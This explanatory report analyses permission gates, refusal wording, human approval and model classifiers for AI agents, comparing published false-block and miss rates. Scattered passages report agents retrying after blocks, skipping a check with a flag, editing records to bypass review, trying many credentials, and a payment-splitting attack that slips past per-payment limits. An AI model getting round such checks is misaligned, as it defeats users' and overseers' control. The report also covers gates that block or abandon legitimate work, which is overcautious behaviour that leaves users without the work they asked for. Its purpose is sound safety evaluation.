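Zheng and colleagues tested how the wording of a refusal affects what an agent does next. In every case, somebody had made the action unsafe while the agent was planning, so retrying was wrong. They gave four small open-weight models four different messages about the same 1,839 blocks.

| Message to the agent | Blocks followed by an unsafe retry |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a reading from a possibly outdated copy | 48.2% |
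| The version changed, with the true current state | 26.6% |
| A precondition failed, with the true current state | 5.2% |
| Which precondition failed, with the value found | 1.6% |

The models differed greatly, which the averages don't show. For three of them, most of the improvement came from including the true state in the message, which cut unsafe retries from about 31% to about 5%. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, still retried after 86.7% of blocks when given the true state, and fell to 13.3% only when the message also identified the problem as a failed precondition. Naming the precondition lowered the overall rate by another 3.6 percentage points. That is below the five-point minimum the team had set in advance for a meaningful difference, but the gate already has this information, so including it takes almost no extra work.

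The gate blocks unsafe retries however its refusal is worded, but discouraging the agent from attempting them saves time and money and gives it fewer occasions to try a route that has no gate. A clear refusal might also discourage some legitimate retries, which the experiment didn't test because it included no cases where a retry would have been right. This risk matters for version checks, which often fire after harmless changes and can't report a failed precondition. They should return the current record and let the agent decide again.

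Agents are designed to look for another path after a denial, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The alternative is often safer, but not always. In an example that Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adapts from the company's incident log, a deployment failed a preliminary check and the agent ran it again with an option that skipped the check. Claude Code therefore tells the agent, with each refusal, to find a safer way and not to work around the block. Codex also returns the reviewer's reasons with a stronger instruction than it gives after an ordinary error, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*.

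Those instructions help, but an agent can ignore them. The gate also has to cover any option that would skip it, and the agent must not be able to change the facts the gate checks. Otherwise, an agent that learns a "production" tag is stopping it from deleting a database might remove the tag.

A limit on repeated blocks prevents loops like the one that trapped the airline agent in Reddy and colleagues' test. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In a run with no user to ask, it originally ended the process, but according to Anthropic's current documentation, it now continues without the blocked action.

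Continuing can be dangerous if the blocked action was half of a pair. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises large British financial firms, describes such a case in its *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London trading firm. In May 2018, the firm had to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, so that the two orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit on a single order. Staff noticed the rejected purchase, split it in two, and resubmitted the first part in time, but they noticed the rejected sale only after the auction had closed. The firm had bought two million shares with no matching sale, and it lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

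The exchange's limit worked as intended, but the response to it caused the loss. An agent that replans after a block can make the same error when it transfers money between two accounts or changes two linked databases. The gate should treat linked actions as one unit, or at least its refusal message should identify the other linked action.

### Asking the user

A user may know that a customer agreed to a change by phone, or that a colleague has finished with a server. But most of the actions that agents ask about are harmless, and people get used to saying yes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. This figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfect reviewer might also approve 97% if nearly all the commands were safe.

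To test how often people notice a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Requiring approval from both the classifier and the testers would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier stopped alone, and would have meant asking a question in every session. The classifier also blocked 800 commands that the testers approved.

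Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue explains only part of the problem, since even fresh testers approved about five in six. They were working in a test environment, where a mistake would not have harmed them, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic, which makes the classifier, ran the comparison and did not report how often the classifier wrongly blocked commands in this test.

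The planted command was also obviously dangerous, unlike a typical user mistake, which is based on a false belief and looks reasonable to the user. A classifier that relies on the user's account can make the same error, so the 89% is weak evidence of how classifiers handle this kind of mistake.

Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, which came from accounts that allow such use of their data. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as bad as deleting rows from a production database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

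These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use. Users also chose their own mode, and people who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. More importantly for user mistakes, the comparison leaves out harm the user explicitly requested, so a case where someone names the wrong database and the agent deletes it would not appear in either figure.

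### Making questions worth answering

Frequent prompts also lead people to turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the action, for example by showing a short command that ran a long script. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in the mode that bypasses permission checks, which suggests that running agents without prompts is common.

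Asking less often helps only if the remaining questions cover the dangerous actions. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reached this conclusion by simulating approvers who became more likely to say yes with each prompt. The best policy depended on the assumed rate of fatigue, so the simulation can't show how many prompts are too many. It also included an attack that split one payment into many small ones. The attack always succeeded without triggering a question when the system limited only single payments, but a limit on the total always stopped it. A limit on single payments would also miss many small payments that a user set up by mistake, so a budget gate on the total is a good way to decide when to ask.

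The content of the prompt matters too. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. When a state check fails, the prompt should also give the fact that made it fail. "Allow `terraform destroy`?" would only have repeated what Grigorev already knew, whereas a prompt listing a database full of students' answers would have shown him his mistake. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they review but only 3% of individual actions, which hints that people engage more with meaningful questions. However, some of those rejections probably reflect a preference for another approach rather than a danger the user spotted.

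*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that better prompts won't be enough if people spend all day supervising agents, because extended use of automation weakens the attention and skills that supervision requires. It recommends pausing deliberately at important decisions, training people to recognise fatigue, and rotating the people who approve actions. A company could do this fairly easily for irreversible actions by sending them for approval to a colleague who has not been approving prompts all afternoon. The colleague is also less likely to share the user's false belief.

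### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London firm meant to sell a $58 million basket of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the one for the value. The system created 349 orders worth $444 billion. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British financial markets, describes what happened next.

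The order system had hard blocks and soft blocks, and traders could override only the soft ones. It listed 711 warnings, 65 of which were hard blocks according to the PRA, in a single window that displayed 18 lines at a time. The trader overrode all the soft warnings without scrolling through the list. The hard blocks, which limited each order to $2 billion and 200 million shares, still cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. A final window then displayed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

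The trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders about 14 minutes later. By then the firm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and it lost $48 million. The loss could have been far larger, but the trading program was spreading the sales over the day, and other controls suspended 242 of the orders. The two regulators later fined the firm about £61.6 million in total.

This error began as a slip that a second look could have caught. The trader did look again, but at a field that multiplied the number of units by the index price. The data feed for that price was down, so the system used −1 instead, and the field displayed −58,000,000, which matched the number the trader expected. After that, the trader was mistaken about the size of the order, and the final window showed the correct total too late to change that belief.

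The FCA concludes that a hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had had such a limit in New York since 2013, but not in London. Within two weeks, the firm added a $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the limit on each order from $2 billion to $250 million.

Even the new basket limit is about 69 times the intended trade. If the trader's only mistake had been an extra zero, the basket would have been $580 million, well below the hard limit but above the $100 million at which a soft warning appeared. A hard limit high enough to allow legitimate trades stops only extreme errors, so warnings still have to catch the plausible ones. A warning is more likely to work if it appears alone and starts with the total. The same is true of an agent's request to approve 349 actions at once.

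### Letting a second model decide

A second model can review every action without getting tired. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a reviewer, which OpenAI introduced for Codex. OpenAI reports that sessions with the reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and that it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. Like the 97% approval rate of Claude Code users, this figure doesn't show how many of the decisions were right.

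Anthropic has published more about how its own classifier works and how often it errs. As the company described it in March 2026, auto mode sorted each action into one of three tiers:

1. It allowed tools that only read, along with narrow actions that the user had approved in advance.
2. It allowed file edits inside the project folder, because the user can normally review and reverse them with version control.
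3. It sent everything else, including most commands and web requests, to the classifier.

The classifier works in two stages. In the first, the model gives a single yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block if in doubt. If the first stage would block the action, the second reviews the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most checks take little time and compute because few actions reach the second stage.

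The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to allow an action, and leaving out the output keeps hostile text on a web page from influencing the decision. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on actions that went beyond the user's request. When Anthropic also left out the user's messages, the classifier missed fewer harmful actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

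The design limits state checks because the classifier doesn't see tool output. If the agent looks up a list of jobs and then cancels one, the classifier sees the cancellation but not the list, so it can't tell whether the job belongs to the user. Codex's reviewer does see tool output and can run its own lookups, though OpenAI notes that it rarely runs them.

Anthropic measured false blocks on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of the legitimate actions and missed 6.6% of the harmful ones. Adding the second stage cut false blocks to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. Since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

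In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged consent, treating a general request, or approval of a similar earlier action, as permission for the action at hand. Anthropic had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this without drawbacks that outweighed the benefit.

### A harder test of the same classifier

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode independently in April 2026 and got much worse results. Their benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 maintenance requests, such as cancelling old computing jobs or restarting faulty services. The user's goal was clear in each, but the exact targets often were not. For example, a request to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" came with similar jobs that belonged to other people or other tickets. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 changes across the 128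 requests.

| Test | Legitimate actions stopped | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own samples | 0.4% of 10,000 | 17% of 52 |
| AmPermBench, all changes | 22 of 111 (19.8%) | 115 of 142 (81.0%) |
| AmPermBench, only changes the classifier reviewed | 22 of 69 (31.9%) | 64 of 91 (70.3%) |

Only 27 of the classifier's 49 blocks on AmPermBench (55%) were correct. A language model labelled the actions using fixed lists of permitted targets, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. Reversing the six disputed labels would barely change the overall miss rate, so labelling errors don't explain the gap between the two tests.

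Both false-block rates can describe the same classifier because they come from different samples. Anthropic's 10,000 actions came from ordinary work, most of which was presumably well within what the user had authorised. AmPermBench put permitted and forbidden targets side by side in nearly every request. If 2% of ordinary actions were as ambiguous as AmPermBench's and the classifier made no errors on the rest, its overall false-block rate would be 0.02 × 19.8%, or about 0.4%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure.

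The samples of harmful actions were also collected differently. Anthropic's 52 actions were ones that an employee had refused or that somebody had flagged afterwards, so the sample excluded errors that nobody noticed. Ji and colleagues compared every change with the list of permitted targets, which catches a wrong target even when the action looks routine.

Finally, 51 of the 115 misses were harmful changes that never reached the classifier. When an agent couldn't find the usual tool, it often edited the project's own records directly, and auto mode allowed such edits without review. The agent wasn't trying to evade the check. In most software projects these edits are harmless, but in the benchmark the files represented live jobs and stored data.

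The classifier became stricter but not much more accurate for high-stakes requests, those concerning production or other shared systems. Its false-block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Ji and colleagues suggest asking for confirmation in such cases instead of refusing. That seems sensible for a production restart, since the user probably knows whether the service is theirs, and such questions should be rare enough that users give them some attention.

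The benchmark is also a good argument for state checks. Its lists of permitted targets came from a mechanical rule that matched the ticket number, owner and environment. Ordinary code could have applied the same rule before each change and avoided nearly all of these errors, if somebody had written the rule and the code had access to the records. The classifier instead had to infer permission from the wording of the request and the agent's commands.

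Anthropic has since added some state checks. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a report on whether any exists. Auto mode also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. The AmPermBench results predate these changes, so current error rates may be lower. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

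### When the gate itself fails

If a gate crashes, times out or loses access to the data it needs, the system still has to either allow the action or refuse it. Reddy and colleagues' airline gates allowed a call if the gate crashed, while Guerin and Guerin's gate refused the action if its outside service did not respond.

The right default depends on the cost of each error. Let *q* be the probability that an action arriving during the failure is harmful, *L* the residual loss if it is, and *D* the cost of stopping a legitimate action. Refusing is cheaper when

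*q* × *L* > (1 − *q*) × *D*

If one action in a thousand is harmful and each false block costs $20 of somebody's time, refusing is worthwhile when a harmful action would cost more than about $20,000. By this estimate, a broken gate should block the deletion of a customer database but let the agent keep editing drafts, so a single default would be wrong for many tools.

The value of *q* may be higher than usual while a gate is down, because the same fault can mislead the user. Citigroup's system had a soft block on baskets worth more than $100 million. When the price feed failed, the trader got only a warning that the total could not be found, and could override it like any other. The same failure had also produced the reassuring −58,000,000 that misled the trader. This is a strong reason to refuse large irreversible actions when the data behind a check is missing.

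Claude Code refuses an action if the reviewing server returns no verdict on it, and it can end the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. If the server isn't reviewing the session at all, Claude Code sends its own requests to a classifier instead. A backup like this makes refusal by default much less disruptive, as long as it doesn't depend on the component that failed.

If a gate asks the user a question and nobody answers, the system still has to decide what to do. When an agent in auto mode tries to delete a critical folder, such as the user's home directory, Claude Code asks the user in the terminal and waits two minutes. If nobody responds, it refuses the deletion and the agent carries on with other work. Pressing any key stops the countdown, so a user who is present has time to read the command. After three unanswered questions, Claude Code refuses further such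 deletions without asking until the user sends a new message.

The agent and the user also need to know whether the gate found a problem or failed to reach a decision. An agent that is wrongly told a precondition failed may change its plan to address a problem that doesn't exist. Claude Code uses a different message when the check produced no usable answer, and in that case Anthropic recommends dealing with the fault in the check rather than adding an exception to the rules.

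## Measuring how often gates stop legitimate actions

Whether a gate should refuse an action, ask about it or only warn depends partly on how often the gate is wrong. A team can't measure this from the gate's log alone, because the log shows what the gate blocked but not what the user wanted.

1. Run the gate in recording mode, where it notes what it would have blocked but lets every action through. Save each action with the request behind it and the state that the gate read.
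2. Take all the would-be blocks and a random sample of the actions the gate allowed.
3. Have people who did not write the rules label each action as legitimate or harmful, without seeing the gate's verdict.
4. Count right and wrong blocks for each gate separately.
5. Report the false-block rate and the block precision together, with the counts behind them.
6. Repeat the count on tasks that nobody used when writing or correcting the rules.
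7. Switch on enforcement for a small share of the work before extending it to the rest, and measure again after any change to the model, the tools or the rules.

Counting each gate separately matters because a good average can hide a bad gate. In Reddy and colleagues' audit of airline gates, 80% of all blocks were correct, but only 5% of the baggage gate's blocks were.

A gate in recording mode blocks nothing, so this mode suits gates that add to existing controls. For an action like deleting a database, enforcing the gate from the first day and reviewing each block within hours is safer. Recording mode also can't show what an agent would have done after a block, because the run continues as if the gate weren't there. The first would-be block in each run is therefore the most reliable one to count.

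### Why a block rate is not an error rate

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure at Uber. The guardrail is a language model that reads each message to or from a customer-facing agent and blocks those outside the agent's job. It doesn't check the agent's tool calls, so its error rates are weak evidence of how often budget gates or state checks err, but Uber's method of measuring them applies well to both.

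Uber tracks how often the guardrail blocks messages for each agent, but Pal and colleagues don't treat that figure as an error rate. If a guardrail blocks 5% of messages, anywhere from none to all of those blocks could be wrong. A sudden rise could come from a wave of abuse or from a new product feature that the rules don't cover. Comparing new rules with the current ones doesn't establish how many blocks are wrong either, because both sets may contain the same error.

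Uber measures error rates by having a stronger model label a sample of messages. The model is shown what the agent is allowed to do but not what the guardrail decided. People then review the cases where the model and the guardrail disagree, and a sample of those where they agree. The team keeps the examples that prompted a rule change separate from the examples that test it, and it puts near-duplicates and messages from related conversations on the same side of the split. New rules run in recording mode on live traffic, then with limited enforcement, and a person must approve each activation.

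Pal and colleagues report a false-block rate below 1% in production but don't give a sample size. On their own benchmark, the best version of the guardrail wrongly blocked 3.6% of legitimate messages. In production, the guardrail also rejected 2.1% of messages without classifying them because they were too long. If the application then refuses those messages, the production false-block rate may leave out most of the legitimate messages that users can't get through.

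The labels can affect the measured false-block rate as much as the gate does. Some messages in Uber's benchmark combine a permitted request with a forbidden one. The false-block rate was 3.6% when Pal and colleagues labelled these as messages to block and 17.1% when they labelled them as messages to allow, although the guardrail's decisions were the same. An agent's command can also be mixed, for example if it deletes nine old files and one that somebody still needs. A team has to decide how to label such commands before it starts counting.

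Retries can also inflate the count of blocked actions. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of four coding agents, the gate refused one agent seven times as it tried to purge a calendar with every credential it could find. Those seven blocks interrupted only one task, so a team should report both blocks and interrupted tasks.

### Recorded runs and artificial tests

Replaying rules over recorded runs that succeeded gives a quicker first estimate than labelling. Yu and colleagues did this and counted the calls their rules would have refused. In the airline setting, one rule would have refused five of the six calls to one tool, which is an alarming rate but a very small sample.

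A successful run can include calls that the policy did not allow. Many of the refusals occurred because the agent had made two changes on one confirmation, and the policy requires a fresh confirmation for each change. The benchmark counted these runs as successes even though the second change was not permitted. With the gate on, the agent could have asked the customer to confirm again and then continued. Replay is therefore good for finding a rule that refuses nearly everything, but much less reliable for estimating a false-block rate of a few percent.

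Artificial tests can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences, including Claude Code's auto mode, by having an agent propose chosen calls and recording each verdict. When the user's message contained the instruction to make the call, auto mode allowed every call, presumably because its classifier treated the instruction as permission. The researchers had to move the instruction to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user message. Auto mode could also judge only the calls its model agreed to make, so its score covers fewer calls than the other defences' scores.

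A request limit can fail a test just because the test runs too fast. In *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes* (2026), the test software sent about 250 samples a second to a monitor that treats 60 requests a minute as suspicious. The monitor correctly flagged this traffic, which raised its false-positive count. A team testing a gate that budgets the number of actions needs to replay the actions at their original speed.

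### When mistakes are rare

Suppose agents attempt 10,000 actions, of which 20 are destructive mistakes, and a gate catches 18 of them. The table compares two false-block rates, which are close to the two published results for auto mode. It assumes each false block costs $20 of somebody's time.

| | 0.4% false blocks | 20% false blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Right blocks | 18 | 18 |
| Wrong blocks (of 9,980 legitimate actions) | 40 | 1,996 |
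| Block precision | 31% | 0.9% |
| Cost of the wrong blocks | $800 | $39,900 |
| Average loss per mistake at which the gate pays for itself | $44 | $2,200 |

Even a false-block rate of 0.4% makes more than two-thirds of the blocks wrong when legitimate actions outnumber mistakes by about 500 to one. At that ratio, the gate stops about two legitimate actions for every mistake it could catch.

Low precision doesn't necessarily make a gate a bad investment. By the same comparison of residual loss *L* with delay cost *D* as for a broken gate, a gate with block precision *p* is worth having when

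*L* / *D* > (1 − *p*) / *p*

A gate with 31% precision is worth having if a mistake costs more than about 2.2 times as much as a delay. At 0.9% precision, a mistake has to cost about 111 times as much. Deleting a customer database costs more than $2,200, so by this arithmetic even the gate with 0.9% precision would be worth having for deletions, though it would be a poor choice for edits to drafts.

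The length of each delay matters as much as the number of delays. A user at the keyboard may clear a wrong block in a minute, but a blocked overnight job may wait until morning and miss a deadline. If each of the 40 wrong blocks cost $500 instead of $20, the better gate would save money only if the average mistake cost more than about $1,100.

The calculation also assumes that people keep reviewing blocks carefully. With the worse gate, they would have to clear about 111 false blocks for every correct one, and if they began approving by habit, they would let some of the 18 mistakes through. A gate therefore tends to prevent less loss as false blocks become more common.

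Block precision, the share of blocked actions that are harmful, can't be carried over from a test to ordinary work, because harmful actions make up a much larger share of the actions in tests. In its strictest configuration, the open-source system described in *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) blocked all 280 attacks and 18 of 50 legitimate actions (36%), a precision of 94%. If the same gate checked 10,000 actions that included 20 mistakes, caught all 20, and still stopped 36% of the legitimate actions, its precision would be about 0.6%.

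The true frequency of destructive mistakes is unknown, and 20 in 10,000 is only an illustration. The true rate is probably low for current agents, because even when *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* gave agents opportunities to cross a boundary, those without a gate did so in only 4 of 60 runs under neutral instructions.

Rare mistakes also make the miss rate hard to measure. In the example with 0.4% false blocks, the gate allows 9,942 actions, two of which are harmful. A reviewer who checks 500 of them at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing at least one of the harmful ones. Random sampling works well for false blocks, but finding misses requires incident reports, closer review of high-stakes actions, or mistakes that the team plants on a test copy.

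### What a zero means

A test that finds no false blocks only puts an upper limit on how common they could be. Suppose a gate stops none of *n* legitimate actions. The highest false-block rate *f* that would still produce this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05

If a gate blocks none of *n* legitimate actions in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-block rate is about 3/*n*. A gate with no false blocks in 50 legitimate actions could therefore still have a true rate of nearly 6%, and one with none in 160 could have a rate of nearly 2%. To show that a gate stops less than 0.4% of legitimate actions, a team would need to test about 750 of them without a false block.

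The same calculation applies to block precision. All 161 blocks by Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate were right, but up to 1.9% of its blocks could still be wrong. The formula assumes that the cases are independent, and these were not, because they came from repeated attempts at the same 50 tasks. This problem is greater for Lyu and colleagues' zero in 84,000 harmless cases, which rests on only six different scripted cases.

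A large sample from one source has a similar weakness. *Architectural Obsolescence* found no false positives in 10,000 samples and calculates that the true rate is below 0.038%. But the samples came from templates that matched what the gate was designed for, so that limit applies only to similar inputs.

In Fokou's main result, the default configuration of Parallax also blocked no legitimate actions. Parallax checks each tool call against fixed rules, then applies a pattern matcher and a small classifier trained to recognise malicious instructions, and passes uncertain cases to a separate language model. Fokou fed 50 legitimate actions, including file edits, emails and build commands, straight into these checks. The maximum-security configuration blocked 18 of them.

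The small classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. It was trained on texts in which somebody tries to manipulate a model, and it misclassified harmless files, emails and web requests as such texts with complete confidence. The default configuration avoids this by sending seven types of action to the language model instead of the classifier. The fixed rules and the pattern matcher made no false blocks in either configuration, so reporting only the overall rate of 36% would not have shown which part needed repair.

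The language model caused the other four false blocks, all on commands that it couldn't judge without knowing what the agent was doing. Those commands go through the same checks in both configurations. Fokou attributes the difference to the model's randomness and notes that the blocks might not recur. By the same reasoning, the default configuration could have blocked all four on another run, for a false-block rate of 8%. Running each of the 50 actions ten times would give a much better estimate of the true rate.

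### New tasks and new models

Fokou's zero also comes from a test run after Fokou had added rules and 17 patterns to catch attacks that the first version missed. Correcting rules this way is sensible, but the final numbers measure performance on cases that had already shaped the rules, and the rules will probably do somewhat worse on new cases.

Changing the agent's model can matter even more. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for protecting an agent's long-term memory, uses a small language model to verify the agent's proposed actions. The same verifier wrongly rejected 8% of benign cases when the agent was GLM-5 and 32% when it was Kimi-K2.5, presumably because the two agents gave it different material to judge.

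Replacing the model inside the gate has a large effect too. Uber tried five models on the same three sets of legitimate messages. The one it chose approved 99% to 100% of them, while the smallest approved 49% to 67%. A gate written in ordinary code has no model to replace, but its false-block rate can still change if a new agent attempts different actions.

### Counting runs instead of actions

A run usually contains many actions, so the share of runs that a gate interrupts can be much higher than the share of actions it stops. If a run has 50 legitimate actions and a gate has a 0.4% chance of wrongly stopping each one, independently of the others, it will interrupt 1 − 0.996⁵⁰, or about 18%, of legitimate runs. Users notice interrupted runs, so a team should also calculate the share of legitimate runs that the gate interrupts.

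In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) wrote five general rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Each rule requires an approval before a certain kind of risky action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or changing a setting. They replayed recorded runs from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, banking and travel tasks. The rules fired on 70.1% of the attacks that had succeeded, but also on 36 of 123 legitimate runs (29.3%, 95% confidence interval 22.0% to 37.8%).

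The main cause was that AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the rules fired on every action of a risky type. They fired on 79.2% of legitimate runs in the banking tasks, where users routinely ask the agent to pay somebody, and on 11.1% in the travel tasks. Real approval records might lower both figures considerably.

Kekatos and colleagues also ran the rules on a separate collection of 483 attacks. Three different rule-checking programs flagged the same 347, so better logic software would not have helped. One of the programs has a mathematically verified core, but it can only apply the rules to the records it receives. Kekatos and colleagues consider the rules suitable for picking out runs for human review, not for blocking. Their 29.3% measures only how often a gate would have fired, because nobody reran the agents to see how many tasks would have failed.

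Dai and Wang (2027) reran the agents in *AGENTGUARD* and measured lost work directly. AgentGuard is a set of 15 written instructions derived from 461 recorded failures by coding agents. The instructions are not a gate, but the study shows how to measure a safeguard's benefits and drawbacks in the same runs.

Dai and Wang tested it on 100 new tasks, each combining legitimate work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. Claude Code attempted each task three times with the instructions and three times without.

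| Effect of the instructions | Runs (of 300) |
|---|---|
| Prevented a harmful or improper action, with no legitimate work lost | 100 |
| Prevented such an action, but lost legitimate work | 29 |
| No effect | 139 |
| Lost legitimate work only | 25 |
| Caused a new improper action only | 6 |
| Caused a new improper action and lost legitimate work | 1 |

The instructions improved safety in 129 runs and reduced the legitimate work completed in 55. Often the agent dealt with the planted problem correctly, then abandoned other work it could have finished safely. The number of fully successful runs still rose from 65 to 105, because a run couldn't fully succeed if the agent mishandled the planted problem.

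Three reviewers independently labelled every run and agreed well, but they could see which runs had the instructions, which may have influenced their judgement. Every task also contained a planted problem, so the experiment can't show how much the instructions would reduce the work completed on ordinary tasks without one.

### Comparing the published rates

The rates below come from very different samples and count different things. Some are estimates from published totals.

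| Gate | Kind of gate | Sample | Wrongly stopped | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, Anthropic's test | Model classifier | Real sessions of Anthropic's staff | 0.4% of 10,000 | Legitimate actions |
| Auto mode, AmPermBench | Model classifier | 128 requests with similar-looking targets | 19.8% (22 of 111) | Legitimate changes |
| StateMirror, live | State check, warnings only | 385 programming tasks | About 0.1% (4 of 3,829) | All checked actions |
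| StateMirror, recorded | State check | Actions that a keyword search had flagged | 5.8% (64 of 1,107) | Valid actions |
| Fokou, default | Rules, classifier and model reviewer | 50 test actions | 0 of 50 | Legitimate actions |
| Fokou, maximum security | Rules, classifier and model reviewer | The same 50 actions | 36% (18 of 50) | Legitimate actions |
| Pal and colleagues | Model classifier for messages | Uber's live traffic | Under 1% | Legitimate messages |
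| *PerMIT* | Small model as verifier | Tests with several agent models | 8% to 32% | Benign cases |
| Xia's power-grid gate | State check | Simulated requests close to the voltage limit | 3%, or 37% with 16 extra meters | Safe requests |
| Shu's commit gate | State check at commit | Simulated cases | 0 of 5,899 | Valid actions |
| Zheng and colleagues | State check at commit | 1,600 database trials for each check | 0% (precondition), 80% (version), 100% (any change) | Attempts after a harmless change |
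| Kekatos and colleagues | Rules replayed over records | Benchmark runs without an attack | 29.3% (36 of 123) | Legitimate runs |
| Dai and Wang | Instructions, not a gate | Runs with a planted problem | 18.3% (55 of 300) | All runs |
| Suresh Babu and Indukuri | Model compares possible targets | Office tasks, often with similar names | At least 42% (127 of 300), estimated | All runs |
| Reddy and colleagues | State checks | Simulated airline | 20% (63 of 320) | Blocks |
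| Khan | Budget gate | 40 small tasks under a five-cent cap | About 28% (5 of 18), estimated | Refusals |
| Mohammadi | Budget gate | 300 simulated runs | 86% refused, none labelled right or wrong | Orders during the burst |

Comparisons are safest within one study, where the sample stays the same. Fokou tested both configurations on the same 50 actions, and Zheng and colleagues applied their three checks to the same harmless changes. These comparisons show which version of a gate stops more legitimate work, but not how much it would stop in other settings.

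The table lists Auto mode and StateMirror twice each, and each gate's rate is roughly 50 times higher on the harder sample. For these gates, the choice of sample affected the rate more than most design choices in the table did. A difference between published rates of 0.4% and 5.8% is therefore not a good reason to prefer one product to another.

Rates with different denominators are even less comparable. Reddy and colleagues' 20% is the share of blocks that were wrong, so block precision is 80%, but the false-block rate can't be calculated from this figure. Zheng and colleagues present their results as a counterpart to the monitors' 29.3%, but they counted only attempts where something had changed, while Kekatos and colleagues counted whole runs.

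Few of the figures come from ordinary use. Anthropic's 10,000 actions and Uber's messages do, but StateMirror's live figure comes from benchmark tasks. None of these three involves money. The only evidence on spending limits is Khan's 40 tasks and Mohammadi's simulation, because the operators of DX Terminal Pro published no count of rejected trades. It is therefore unknown how often a spending limit stops work that the user would have been willing to pay for.

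A company could fill this gap itself fairly easily, because its records show what each finished run cost. It can apply a proposed cap to last month's runs and list those the cap would have stopped. In the earlier example of 400 runs a day, a cap of $25.70 would stop about 120 legitimate runs in 30 days, plus any runaways. The company can then ask the people who requested the listed runs whether they would have paid for them. If the gate reserves money before each call, the test has to include those reservations.

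### Dose limits on infusion pumps

Hospitals have kept records of similar limits for much longer. A smart infusion pump, which gives a patient medicine at a set rate, compares the rate a nurse enters with limits in a drug library. A hard limit makes staff change the entry or stop using the library. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps* (2026), Souza, Mourad and colleagues, who all work for the pump manufacturer Baxter, analysed 13.7 million infusions at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. The pumps gave about 33 alerts per 100 infusions, of which 2.5 came from hard limits, and staff overrode 96.4% of the alerts they could override. An override doesn't prove that the alert was wrong, though many of the overridden alerts probably concerned routine changes of dose. The study also counts every hard-limit block as a "good catch" without checking whether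 the entry was a mistake, and these blocks make up 68% of its good catches.

*Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care* (Melton, Timmons and colleagues, 2019) reviewed by hand 20 of the 160 attempts to exceed a hard maximum that pumps stopped in a neonatal intensive care unit. The 160 included doses many times too high. Of the 20 reviewed, 15 were real discrepancies. In the other five, nurses had apparently entered a high rate to fill the tubing quickly before treatment. That is a block precision of 75%, but with only 20 cases the true figure could be from about 53% to 89%. Alerts also came in clusters, and in one month a single patient accounted for 75% of that month's alerts, so a sample from a short period could mislead.

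Alert rates can fall as staff and limits adjust. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* (Alamer and Alanazi, 2023) cites a hospital study in which alerts fell from about 4% to 1.16% within three months of introducing the pumps. It also describes departments that bypassed the drug library 34% of the time, partly because some limits were too strict. Those infusions could not produce an alert or a false block. A team that measures an agent's gates should therefore count the runs in which users had switched them off, because false blocks may fall simply because fewer people use the gates.
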